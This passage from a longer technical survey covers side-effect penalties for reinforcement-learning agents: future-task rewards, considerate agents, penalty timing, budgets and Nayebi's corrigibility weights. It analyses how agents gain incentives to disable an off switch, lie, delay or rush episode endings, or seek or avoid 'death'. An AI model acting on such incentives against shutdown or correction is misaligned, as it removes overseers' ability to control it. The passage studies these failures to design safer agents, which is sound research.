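
Each goal or coin gave a reward of 1. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the Soko-coin tasks require irreversible actions.

The agents used Q-learning and learned the auxiliary reward as they explored, estimating it from a sample of 10 future tasks. They built the baseline from their experience of the no-op, which was treated as leaving the state unchanged wherever they had not tried it. An exact model of the no-op gave similar results.

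The exact version of the method computes the value of reaching each goal from each state, which takes too much memory in larger environments. The approximate version trains a small neural network to estimate these values. The network processes the agent's state and the goal in separate parts, then combines the results into a single value. After each move the agent makes, the approximate version updates the estimates for 10 goals drawn from a store of 100 states the agent has visited.

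For each method, Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.3 to 1,000. They kept the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the approximate version. In their 2019 experiments, they chose the weight with the best hidden performance score. The newer rule is more realistic because a designer can apply it without knowing which side effects to look for.

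The table gives the average number of interference behaviours (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other environments) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes. The exact agents used 10 random seeds and the approximate agents used 50.

| Environment | No auxiliary reward | Return to starting state | Future tasks, exact, no baseline | Future tasks, exact, with baseline | Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | Future tasks, approximate, with baseline |
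|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The reward for returning to the starting state works in Vase, where the agent can reach its goal without doing anything irreversible. In Box and Soko-coin, the agent loses this reward whichever way it completes the task, so it takes the shortest path. The future task reward still differs between the paths, because some future tasks involve moving the boxes.

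Every exact agent converged to the optimal policy for its reward, so the exact results show what the rewards make optimal rather than how well the agents learned. The baseline removes interference in Sushi and makes no difference in the other environments, where nothing moves by itself. The exact version ran out of memory on Soko-coin-3, where the approximate agent caused about one side effect, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

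The experiments leave some of the paper's main arguments untested. All five environments are deterministic, and only one contains anything that changes on its own. None resembles the open-door example, and the comparison doesn't include relative reachability or attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction. The case against the stepwise baseline therefore rests on the analysis of that example.

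### Objections from the paper's reviewers

One reviewer argued that the method requires too much, since it needs an optimal policy for reaching every possible goal. The reviewer suggested that a designer who had all of those would probably also have a policy that avoids side effects. But an agent can learn how to reach any state by exploring, as the approximate agents did to some extent, and still not know which states people want. The objection that the method needs too many computing resources is harder to answer, since the exact method already ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins.

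Another reviewer argued that a robot in a museum would need a future task for every statue, whereas a general rule against irreversible actions would protect them all. This is less of a problem when each goal is a complete state, because every goal then specifies the condition of every statue. If a statue can be either intact or broken, half of all possible goals require any given statue to be intact, and the chance that none of 10 randomly drawn goals does is 1 in 1,024. The reviewer's objection is stronger if the designer writes the list of future tasks by hand, or if the agent draws its goals from states it has already visited and has rarely seen the statues intact.

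Another objection was that the agent might never use anything up, for example refusing to cook eggs for breakfast in case someone wanted a cake later. Since the total auxiliary reward can't exceed β, the most the agent can lose by using the eggs is β times the future-task value that depends on them. If that value is 0.2 and β is 3, the agent will cook any breakfast whose reward exceeds 0.6. Choosing the highest β at which the agent still completes its task prevents paralysis on that task, but the same β may be too high for the next task if that task earns less reward or uses up more.

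## Paying the auxiliary reward only when the episode ends

The future task reward gives the agent a little in every state before the last and the rest in the final state. A designer can also give the whole auxiliary reward at the end, as Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Toryn Klassen, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and Sheila McIlraith do in *Be Considerate*. Their final reward depends on how well other agents will be able to do once the first one has finished. They have in mind a setting like a kitchen shared by several students, where a robot cooks first and somebody else cooks next.

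### The reward on the last move

On a move from s to s′, the agent receives

- r(s, a) if s′ is not terminal
- r(s, a) + γβF(s′) if s′ is terminal

F(s′) measures how good the final state is for whoever acts next. The agent receives this term once, on the move that ends the episode. In an episode of T moves, the last reward is already discounted by γᵀ⁻¹, so the extra γ brings the discount on F to γᵀ, which is the discount for time T, when the next agent takes over.

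Adding γβF(s′) to the last reward has the same effect as setting V∗(s′) = βF(s′) in the terminal state, instead of 0, and leaving the Bellman equation for every other state unchanged. The earlier results about β still hold, so a larger β never lowers the expected discounted value of F and never raises the agent's own task reward.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also put a weight on the agent's own reward and call both weights "caring coefficients". In their experiments, they kept the weight on the agent's own reward at 1. If it were 0, the agent would ignore its task reward.

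### Whose future counts

The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so the designer supplies a finite set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). V(s′) is the return someone can expect if they take over in state s′. Each V can represent a different person, a different guess about the same person, or a combined measure for a group. The agent needs only these values and doesn't have to know what actions the others can take. The values needn't assume optimal behavior, so they can reflect what people actually do.

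*Be Considerate* gives three ways to turn the distribution into a single number:

- expected value: F(s′) = Σ P(V) V(s′)
- worst case: F(s′) is the smallest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability
- losses only: F(s′) = Σ P(V) min{ V(s′), V(s₀) }

One gridworld shows how the three auxiliary rewards differ. Six agents enter at different places, and each wants to play with a doll and then leave the way it came. With β = 10, the first agent puts the doll near most of the others under the expected-value reward. Under the worst-case reward, it puts the doll where the walk for the agent furthest away is as short as possible. Under the losses-only reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things harder for agent 6. With no auxiliary reward, it takes the doll home.

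The losses-only form removes the reward for improving on the starting state, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that the agent may still do harm and then just enough good to balance it. This can happen within a single value function. For example, a robot could leave the next cook's knife dirty, then save the cook the same amount of time by leaving the pans within reach.

The designer can also give each agent its own weight. In another gridworld, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 if anyone walks through it. When the first agent gives agent 2 a weight of 0, it walks through the garden, and at a weight of 1 it goes around. At a weight of 10 it takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which protects the garden but also forces agent 3 to take the longer path. If the fence prevents one crossing, it saves agent 2 a loss of 20, so building it becomes worthwhile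 somewhere above a weight of 2.5.

It is an open question where the distribution should come from. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate one could lead the agent to do harm, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Two later papers extend the approach. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) applies it to some effects on what other agents know and believe. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way for an agent to take account of people with different values.

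### Kitchens and keys

The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* tests the expected-value form in four kitchen tasks, with a reward of −1 per action and β = 1. It compares three agents. One has no auxiliary reward. Another values the final state as if it were going to do the next task itself, as in the reward of Krakovna and colleagues without a baseline. The third uses the next agent's real values. Each entry gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next agent.

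| Auxiliary reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| The agent's own future value | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's future value | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, an open fridge spoils the remaining ingredients, and closing it takes one step. Either auxiliary reward is enough to make the first agent close it, because the next agent has the same abilities. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy. Cleaning the kitchen well enough for the first agent takes one step, but disinfecting it so that it is safe for the next cook takes two. In Salt, a tall agent that imagines only its own return puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it.

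In Cookies, the agent turns on an oven it has no use for, which saves the next cook two steps of preheating. It would get no reward for this under the losses-only form. In all four tasks the agent knew exactly who would come next, so the results support using other agents' values but don't test how well the method works when the agent is uncertain about them.

In Craft-World, a larger gridworld, two agents each have to build a box, one after the other. This requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent at 700 values of β between 0 and 7. At β = 0, it left with the key, so the second agent couldn't build anything. At small positive values, it returned the key before leaving. At larger values, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent. This greatly reduced its own reward and lowered the average reward of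 the two agents.

The formula predicts this fall. With γ = 1, the first agent maximises its own reward plus β times the second agent's. At β = 1 this is the sum of the two rewards, so none of the first agent's other policies gives a higher total than its optimal one. When β is above 1, the first agent will give up more than one unit of its own reward to provide one unit to the second, which lowers the total.

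### Side effects on other agents' plans and goals

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, apply the same idea to symbolic planning, which describes a state by the list of facts that are true in it. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that reaches a goal. There is no reward and no discounting, and Klassen and colleagues judge side effects by the state in which the plan ends. They define three kinds:

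- A fluent side effect is a fact that the plan changed although the goal didn't ask for it.
- A goal side effect is a goal that another agent could have reached at the start and no longer can.
- A policy side effect is a particular way of reaching a goal that no longer works for another agent, even if a different way still does.

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares. The direct route blocks all three of the animals' possible goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and with a better plan it blocks only one goal, though the raccoon needs a new route to its fountain.

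To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues add a second phase to the planning problem. Once the truck reaches its goal, a special action copies the final state. For each goal on a list, the planner then either finds actions by which the animal reaches that goal from the copied state, which adds no penalty, or adds the goal's weight to the plan's total penalty. It restores the copied state before moving to the next goal. The truck's own moves add no penalty, so a plan with the lowest total minimizes the total weight of the animal's blocked goals, however long the truck's detour.

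They compared plans on 12 problems. In the truck problem, the ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked three goals. The plan with the fewest changes altered 13 facts and still blocked all three. In one floor-painting problem, minimising changes reduced them from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Counting changes is therefore a poor way to measure what others can still do. Plans that minimised goal side effects blocked one goal in the truck problem and none in the other 11. Finding these plans took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary plans.

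Klassen and colleagues call their treatment of the future somewhat myopic because it considers only what others can do immediately after the plan ends, not longer sequences of goals.

### The same damage under four payment rules

Suppose an agent does damage of size 1 at time 0, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Unless the agent repairs it, the damage remains through the final state. The table gives the total discounted penalty under four rules. In the last column, the agent repairs the damage at step 2 and the episode ends at step 4.

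| When the agent pays | Ends at step 4 | Ends at step 20 | Never ends | Repaired at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step, including the last | 4.10 | 8.91 | 10 | 1.90 |
| Only at the end | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| A share 1 − γ before the end, in full at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Once, when it does the damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For an episode that ends at step T, the first rule gives a total of (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) and the second gives γᵀ. The third rule is the weighting of Krakovna and colleagues, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the task ends at each step. Stepwise inaction uses the fourth rule.

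### Hurrying and delaying

Under the first rule, ending at step 4 instead of step 20 reduces the agent's penalty by 4.81. To get this reduction, the agent may leave part of its task undone or do more damage. Suppose it could end at step 4 only by causing further damage that appears in the final state. Each unit of this damage would add 0.656 to the penalty, so the agent would accept up to 7.3 units of it to stop being penalized for the first unit.

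The same effect occurs with any negative reward per step. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias and notes that an agent may choose a faster way to end the episode than completing the task. Designers also use this effect on purpose. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes a landing task that uses only negative rewards because its episodes usually end in a successful landing.

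An agent penalized only when the episode ends has a reason to delay ending it. Suppose it has earned its task reward and only has to walk out of the door. Leaving now incurs a penalty of βd, where d is the size of the damage. Waiting one step discounts that penalty to γβd, so the agent waits unless the penalty for the extra step exceeds (1 − γ)βd, which is 0.1 in this example. It faces the same choice on the next step, so if it waits once, it will wait forever. Greater damage gives it a stronger reason to do so. With a penalty of 1 per step, as in the kitchen, an agent with γ = 0.9 would leave only if βd were below 10.

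If the agent receives the task reward R on its last move, waiting also delays R. The agent then finishes as soon as it can if R > γβd and never finishes if R < γβd.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognise this problem and prove that it disappears if γ = 1, every task reward is negative and some policy is certain to reach a terminal state from anywhere. Every optimal policy then ends the episode with probability 1, because an endless episode would have a total reward of minus infinity and any policy that is certain to end the episode does better. In the calculation above, the gain from waiting, (1 − γ)βd, is zero at γ = 1, so any negative reward per step outweighs it. Their experiments all used γ = 1, so they don't show what happens with discounting.

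The third rule gives the agent no reason to hurry or delay, as long as the damage stays the same size. If the damage would disappear on its own at step 10, the agent would lose 1 by ending at step 4 but only 0.65 by ending at step 20, so it would have a reason to wait. That may be acceptable, since the next person would find the room in order.

The fourth rule is also neutral about when to end, but repairing the damage earns nothing back, as with the open front door.

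### Positive auxiliary rewards

If the term rewards something good, such as an option that is still open, the numbers in the table become gains and the incentives reverse. An agent that receives the reward at every step earns 4.10 by step 4 and 8.91 by step 20, so it prolongs the episode. An agent that receives it only at the end earns 0.66 if the episode ends at step 4, 0.12 if it ends at step 20, and nothing if it never ends, so it finishes early. Under the third rule, the agent earns 1 in every case, so it has no incentive to change when the episode ends. A one-off bonus for each gain also leaves that timing alone, but it can encourage the agent to lose and regain the same thing repeatedly, as with the bicycle that rode in circles.

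The sign can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. A designer can score the same kitchen by what the next cook has lost or can still do, and the two scores differ by a constant. This constant can determine whether the agent has an incentive to end the episode under either of the first two rules, but not under the third, where the weights always sum to 1.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove an extreme version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. They define death as the point after which the agent no longer observes or acts, and show that a value-maximising agent treats it like a terminal state. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses such an action as soon as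 one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore switch the agent from avoiding death to choosing it.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for learning algorithms, includes two tasks for detecting this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a terminal state. The reward is always +1 in one task and always −1 in the other, so an algorithm that favours early or late endings regardless of reward will do well on only one of them.

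Language-model agents trained with a discounted reward for success also make shorter attempts. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to carry out tasks across several apps, with one reward for success at the end and smaller ones for progress. With γ = 0.95, the two smaller models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than those of models trained by a standard method without discounting. Removing the discount raised the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Discounting reduced completion mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

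Ma and colleagues also found that when a reward is given affects learning, even if the total is the same. They compared adding the final progress to the score of the whole attempt with crediting each turn for the progress made on it. Without discounting, both methods gave every attempt the same total score, but the models completed 2 to 6 percentage points more tasks when each turn received its own credit. A designer could also spread a terminal impact penalty over the episode, using a shaping reward whose potential isn't reset to zero at the end.

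Another remedy is to make the agent indifferent to episode length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between episodes of the same length and to choose at random among the available lengths. Such an agent would compare penalties only within a column of the table. The damage would still count against the agent under all four rules, but the agent could no longer reduce the penalty by changing when the episode ends.

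### Tasks that never end

A robot that looks after a building may have no terminal state. If the auxiliary term applies only at the end, the agent then behaves as if β were 0. The third rule still works, but it becomes the first rule with a smaller weight. At γ = 0.9, applying 0.1 of the term at every step is the same as applying all of it with a tenth of the β. The only remaining choice is whether to penalize the agent at every step while the damage lasts or once when it occurs.

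The designer could create an ending, for example by inspecting the building every 100 steps and penalizing the agent for whatever is out of place. If the schedule is fixed, the agent can't postpone an inspection. But at γ = 0.9, damage done just after one inspection has almost no effect on the agent's present value, because the penalty at the next inspection is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003. The inspections would have to be frequent, or γ close to 1.

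### Damage repaired before the end

An agent penalized only at the end of the episode gets no penalty for damage it has repaired by then. This gives it a good reason to clean up, and lets it move chairs aside to wash the floor. But somebody may have needed the chairs in the meantime. *Be Considerate* gives the example of an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped using it. If the agent puts the tool back on its way out, the final state shows no damage, though others may have been waiting for hours. The third rule does penalize temporary damage, but only lightly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for two steps of damage is about 0.02.

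Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the auxiliary reward at every step when agents share an environment at the same time. Instead of the value of the final state, the agent receives β times the reward that the other agents are expected to get on that step. They tested this in Craft-World with two agents that need the same key.

| Weight | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
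|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key takes the first agent one step and saves the second agent 90, so it becomes worthwhile at β = 1/90. Waiting for the other agent takes 8 steps and saves 8, so it becomes worthwhile at β = 1. This version requires more information than the terminal one, since the designer has to supply the other agents' reward functions and assume that those agents follow fixed policies. The state also has to include both agents, which makes the problem larger, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues removed the option of carrying extra materials to keep it manageable.

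## Choosing the weight: sums, budgets and strict priority

The right penalty weight β depends on the units of the task reward and the deviation measure, and on how much damage the designer would accept for a given gain. Lindner and colleagues give β a Bayesian interpretation, in which the penalty expresses a prior belief about good behaviour and β controls how far the agent may depart from it. These considerations don't determine a value for β, so designers usually adjust it until the agent behaves well. If the agent can do serious harm, even one trial with too low a weight may be unacceptable.

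### Lowering the weight in safe steps

Naiff and Goel discuss the cautious approach of starting with a high weight and lowering it, but Lindner and colleagues point out that fixed steps can skip the useful range. In the two-route example, that range runs from 0.77 to 5.90. If a designer starts at 12.5 and subtracts 6 each time, the agent does nothing at 12.5 and 6.5, then breaks the vase at 0.5.

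Turner has worked out how small the steps need to be. As in the two-route example, the agent switches plans when β falls to the ratio of the extra reward to the extra impact. This can differ from the new plan's overall ratio of reward to impact. Suppose mowing a lawn earns $20 for one hour and a newspaper round earns $45 for four. The round pays $11.25 an hour on average, but its three extra hours earn only $25, so it is the better job only for someone who values an hour at less than about $8.33.

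Suppose that task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no impact. A plan must earn at least 0.4 to be useful. The best acceptable plan earns 0.7 with an impact of at most 1, and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10.

- At β = 0.3, the best acceptable plan is worth at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it beats any plan that earns less than 0.4.
- A catastrophic plan is worth at most 1 − 10β, so doing nothing beats it until β falls to 0.1.

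Between these weights, the agent is useful and causes no catastrophe. A designer who divides β by less than three at each step can't skip this range. If we compare the catastrophic plan with an acceptable plan that earns 0.4, instead of with doing nothing, the lower limit falls to about 0.067 and the range widens to a factor of 4.5.

To use this result, the designer needs only a rough idea of how much more impact a catastrophe has than a useful plan, but the first weight still has to be high enough. Turner suggests basing this weight on the impact of something trivial, such as making one paperclip.

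### When every action has large effects

Turner's result assumes that the impact measure scores catastrophes much higher than useful plans. That assumption fails in the chaotic environments that Lindner and colleagues describe, where most penalty weights make the agent do nothing and the rest barely restrain it.

It takes surprisingly little sensitivity to cause this in the two-route example. Suppose harmless disturbances add n to the charge for every move, while standing still adds nothing. The discounted total is 3.439n for the four moves of the short route and 4.686n for the six moves of the long one, so the values become

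- short route: 0.729 − β(0.28 + 3.439n)
- long route: 0.590 − β(0.10 + 4.686n)
- staying put: 0

The long route is optimal at some weight only if n is below about 0.067, a third of the penalty for breaking the vase. At n = 0.1, the agent breaks the vase at every weight below 1.17 and stands still at every higher weight.

Lindner and colleagues oppose making the agent worse at predicting such disturbances, because it needs good predictions to avoid real side effects. In their view, the deviation measure must instead distinguish a slight change in the weather from a hurricane.

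### A budget for impact

A designer may find it easier to decide how much impact is acceptable than what a unit of impact is worth. The agent can then maximise its task reward J(π) subject to a cap K on its total charge:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ K

The Lagrangian of this problem moves the cap into the objective, with β as the multiplier:

L(π, β) = J(π) − β { C(π) − K }

If a policy keeps within the budget, the term in braces is zero or negative. Hence, for every β ≥ 0,

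J(π) ≤ L(π, β) ≤ V∗(β) + βK

Every weight β therefore gives an upper limit, V∗(β) + βK, on the reward the agent can get within the budget K. Since V∗ is convex with slope −C, this limit is lowest at the weight where the optimal policy's charge C drops from above K to below it.

With K = 0.2 in the original example, without disturbances, the charge drops from 0.28 to 0.10 at β ≈ 0.77, where the limit is 0.514 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.667. The long route earns only 0.590, and the short route exceeds the budget. To earn 0.667, the agent has to choose at random, taking the short route with probability 5/9 and the long route otherwise, which makes its average charge exactly 0.2.

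The optimal policy must generally be randomised when the budget falls between the penalties at two neighbouring corners of the achievable set. With a single budget, mixing two deterministic policies is always enough, because the solution lies on the edge between those corners. A deterministic policy is enough if the budget equals the penalty at a corner or exceeds the penalty the agent would incur without a budget.

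A budget on the average over runs allows the agent to break the vase in five runs out of nine. A cap on each run prevents this, provided that the state records how much of the budget the agent has used. The agent then takes the long route every time.

Such a cap can also select behaviour that no weight selects, such as the 14-move detour round the vase. With a cap of 0.1 on every run, the agent takes the detour and earns 0.254. If the same cap applies to the average over runs, the agent earns 0.260 by breaking the vase 36% of the time and otherwise staying at home. In Turner's analysis of single plans, every plan that is optimal at some weight is also optimal under some cap, but some plans that are optimal under a cap are not optimal at any weight.

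The cap doesn't depend on the units of the task reward. If the designer multiplies all task rewards by 50, the multiplier grows 50-fold too and the behaviour stays the same. But the designer has to know how much impact the task requires, since the agent can't open the door if the cap on every run is below 0.1. Sensitive environments also remain difficult. At n = 0.1, the long route has a charge of 0.569 and the short route 0.624, so only a cap between these figures protects the vase and still allows the agent to complete the task. Above n ≈ 0.144, the long route has the higher charge, so no cap can do both.

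### Putting the task first

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, reverse the roles. They consider side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as a robot dirtying a rug by pushing a box over it. If going round the rug took ten times as long, the owner might prefer the dirt. The agent therefore minimises side effects while giving up at most an amount δ, called the slack, of the best possible task reward J∗:

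minimise C(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J∗ − δ

The slack is in units of task reward, so the designer doesn't have to convert side effects into those units. To find the smallest slack that avoids side effects completely, Saisubramanian and colleagues solve the task twice, once with all actions and once without those that cause side effects. The slack is the difference between the two values. If the task has no solution without the harmful actions, this difference is infinite and the designer has to choose a finite slack.

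The agent enforces the slack in each state by choosing only among actions whose Q-value for the task is within η = (1 − γ)δ of the best. It loses at most η per step, so its total discounted loss is at most η/(1 − γ) = δ.

This rule is safe for the task but can be much stricter than the overall limit. In the two-route example, if only the vase counts as a side effect, the overall limit allows the long route with a slack of 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139, which gives η = 0.0139. Just past the door, the short route is worth 0.81 and the long route 0.656. The difference of 0.154 is far more than η, so the agent has to break the vase. The rule would allow the long route only with a slack of 1.54, more than twice the value of the whole task.

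Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on box-pushing and driving tasks in 15-by-15 grids. The driving agent should slow down for puddles, especially near pedestrians. The agents began with no knowledge of side effects and learned the penalties from feedback. When a person gave the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions, or disapproved of every harmful one, 500 answers were enough to greatly reduce side effects. Demonstrations worked less reliably because they gave no information about states the demonstrator never visited. Raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the computed value tended to reduce side effects further, with little loss on the task.

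Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a weighted sum, with β between 0.1 and 0.9. It did poorly with penalties learned from feedback, but with a perfect model of the side effects it did much better and sometimes matched an agent that knew them in advance. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that slack is better than a well-chosen weight. They also note that an agent with slack will use all of it for even a tiny reduction in side effects, because task reward lost within the slack doesn't count against a policy. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it counts every loss of task reward.

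### Thresholds and noisy estimates

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, keep the task reward separate from a potential-based impact reward and compare the two in a fixed order. If the two were added together, the impact reward could cancel out and leave the optimal policy unchanged, but here the agent considers it separately when choosing an action. In one version, the agent first finds the actions whose expected impact reward reaches a threshold, then takes the one that is best for the task.

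Noisy value estimates cause trouble for agents that rank low impact strictly above task reward. A small error in the impact estimate changes a weighted sum only slightly, but under a strict order it can decide between two equally safe actions, however much they differ in task reward. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) treat actions as tied if their values differ by less than a tolerance τ. They prove that learning then converges to the correct ranking if τ is smaller than every gap between the Q-values of different actions. The designer can't know these gaps in advance, but even with a larger τ, the eventual loss on the top-ranked reward is at most τ/(1 − γ).

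Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested how the threshold method responds to a change of units. They multiplied either reward by a constant and compared the thresholded agent with one that added the two rewards. The test environments included Sokoban, which is a version of the Box environment, Doors, where the agent should close the doors behind it, and Breakable Bottles, where it should not drop bottles on the way to a delivery point. The table gives a hidden performance score, averaged over 5,000 training episodes and 100 trials.

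| Environment | Agent | Original units | Task reward × 100 | Impact reward × 100 | Impact reward × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Sum | −15.0 | −15.0 | 10.9 | −15.0 |
| Sokoban | Threshold | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.5 | −15.0 |
| Doors | Sum | −0.5 | −0.6 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Doors | Threshold | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Breakable Bottles | Sum | 1.5 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Breakable Bottles | Threshold | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

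With a threshold, the agent's behavior barely depends on the units of the task reward, but it still depends on those of the impact reward. When Smith and colleagues made the impact reward 100 times smaller without changing the threshold, the thresholded agent did no better than the weighted-sum agent. The weighted-sum agent did well in all three environments at a weight of 100, which again shows how much its performance depends on finding the right β.

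### Putting safety first

An agent whose first priority is to minimise its impact relative to inaction will do nothing, since only inaction has no impact. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks safety above the task but ranks other safety goals above low impact. An agent is corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction. In Nayebi's model, an assistant sends a message and then acts, switches itself off or waits for a person's approval. Acting without approval disables the off switch. If the assistant waits, the person lets it go ahead or switches it off. Neither the assistant nor the person sees the full state of the world.

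The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights α decrease from first to last:

- U₁, deference, is 1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
- U₂, switch access, is minus the change in the assistant's estimate of the probability that the off switch works.
- U₃, truthfulness, is 1 if everything the assistant tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
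- U₄, low impact, is minus a penalty between 0 and 1.
- U₅, the task reward, lies between −B and B.

The impact penalty adapts attainable utility preservation to an assistant that can't see the state. Let b be the assistant's belief, a probability for each possible state, and b′ its belief after the move and the person's reply. With k auxiliary functions uᵢ that score states between 0 and 1, the penalty is

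(1/k) Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

The original penalty compares the agent's ability to pursue other goals after acting with its ability to do so after a no-op. Here the functions score the states directly, so the penalty measures future options only if the designer builds them into the scores. The assistant can also incur a penalty just by learning something. If it thinks a vase is equally likely to be whole or broken, and the reply reveals that the vase is whole, the expected score for a whole vase rises from 0.5 to 1 even though the vase has not changed.

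### How a weighted sum can act as a ranking

The task reward can differ by at most 2B between any two outcomes, so it can change the sum by at most 2Bα₅. Waiting instead of acting raises U₁ by 2. In the worst case, this change also lowers U₃ by 2, U₄ by 1 and U₅ by 2B. U₂ can't count against waiting, because waiting leaves the switch working. Waiting is therefore always better if

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

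By the same reasoning, telling the truth is better than lying if 2α₃ > α₄ + 2Bα₅. If m is the smallest nonzero impact penalty, avoiding that penalty outweighs any task reward when mα₄ > 2Bα₅. With B = 1 and m = 0.1, the weights 100, 70, 60, 40 and 1 meet all three conditions.

Nayebi's single-step theorem states that under these conditions every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact by the measure above. It maximises the task reward subject to those requirements. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this result doesn't depend on the assistant being uncertain about what people want, whereas in the original off-switch game the agent accepts intervention only if it is uncertain.

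Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that obeying a shutdown instruction has to be worth infinitely more than the task, which no finite weight can express. Nayebi's weights can be finite because the task reward is bounded and the penalties can't be arbitrarily small. When outcomes are random, though, the probability of a penalty can be as small as you like, and a small enough risk barely changes the expected sum. At α₄ = 40, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.004, so a modest gain on the task outweighs the risk. A strict ranking would rule out any action that carries such a risk, however small, which includes most useful actions.

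### What happens when the terms are learned

In practice, the assistant has to learn the five terms and may plan imperfectly. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the amounts by which the left side exceeds the right in the conditions for waiting, truthfulness and low impact. Nayebi proves that the probability of violating any of the three is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_plan + 4ε_model)

Here ε_plan is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the optimum, and ε_model is the largest error, over all possible histories, in the learned sum. Machine learning normally controls the average error, which can be tiny even when the largest error is not.

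Larger weights increase the margins, but they also magnify the errors. For the example weights, the margins are 38, 78 and 2, so the first factor is about 0.54. If each learned term is wrong by at most 0.001, the sum can be wrong by up to 0.271. Even with perfect planning, the bound on the probability of failure is then 0.54 × 4 × 0.271 ≈ 0.58.

Nayebi extends the bound to several steps, for assistants that may create other agents with the same five terms. The assistant's current action can affect all its later rewards, so each margin must also exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest possible reward in one step. Δ₁ is at most 2M, so this condition cannot hold once γ reaches ½. Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards in that case, but clipping every step's reward to a smaller range also shrinks the margin.

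The condition on the impact term is stricter still. Nayebi puts the limit at γ = 1/3 when every nonzero penalty is 1. But α₁, α₂ and α₃ must all be larger than α₄, so M is more than 4α₄, while Δ₃ is less than α₄. The condition therefore requires γ below 1/9, which means the multi-step guarantee covers only assistants that give each step less than a ninth of the weight of the step before it.

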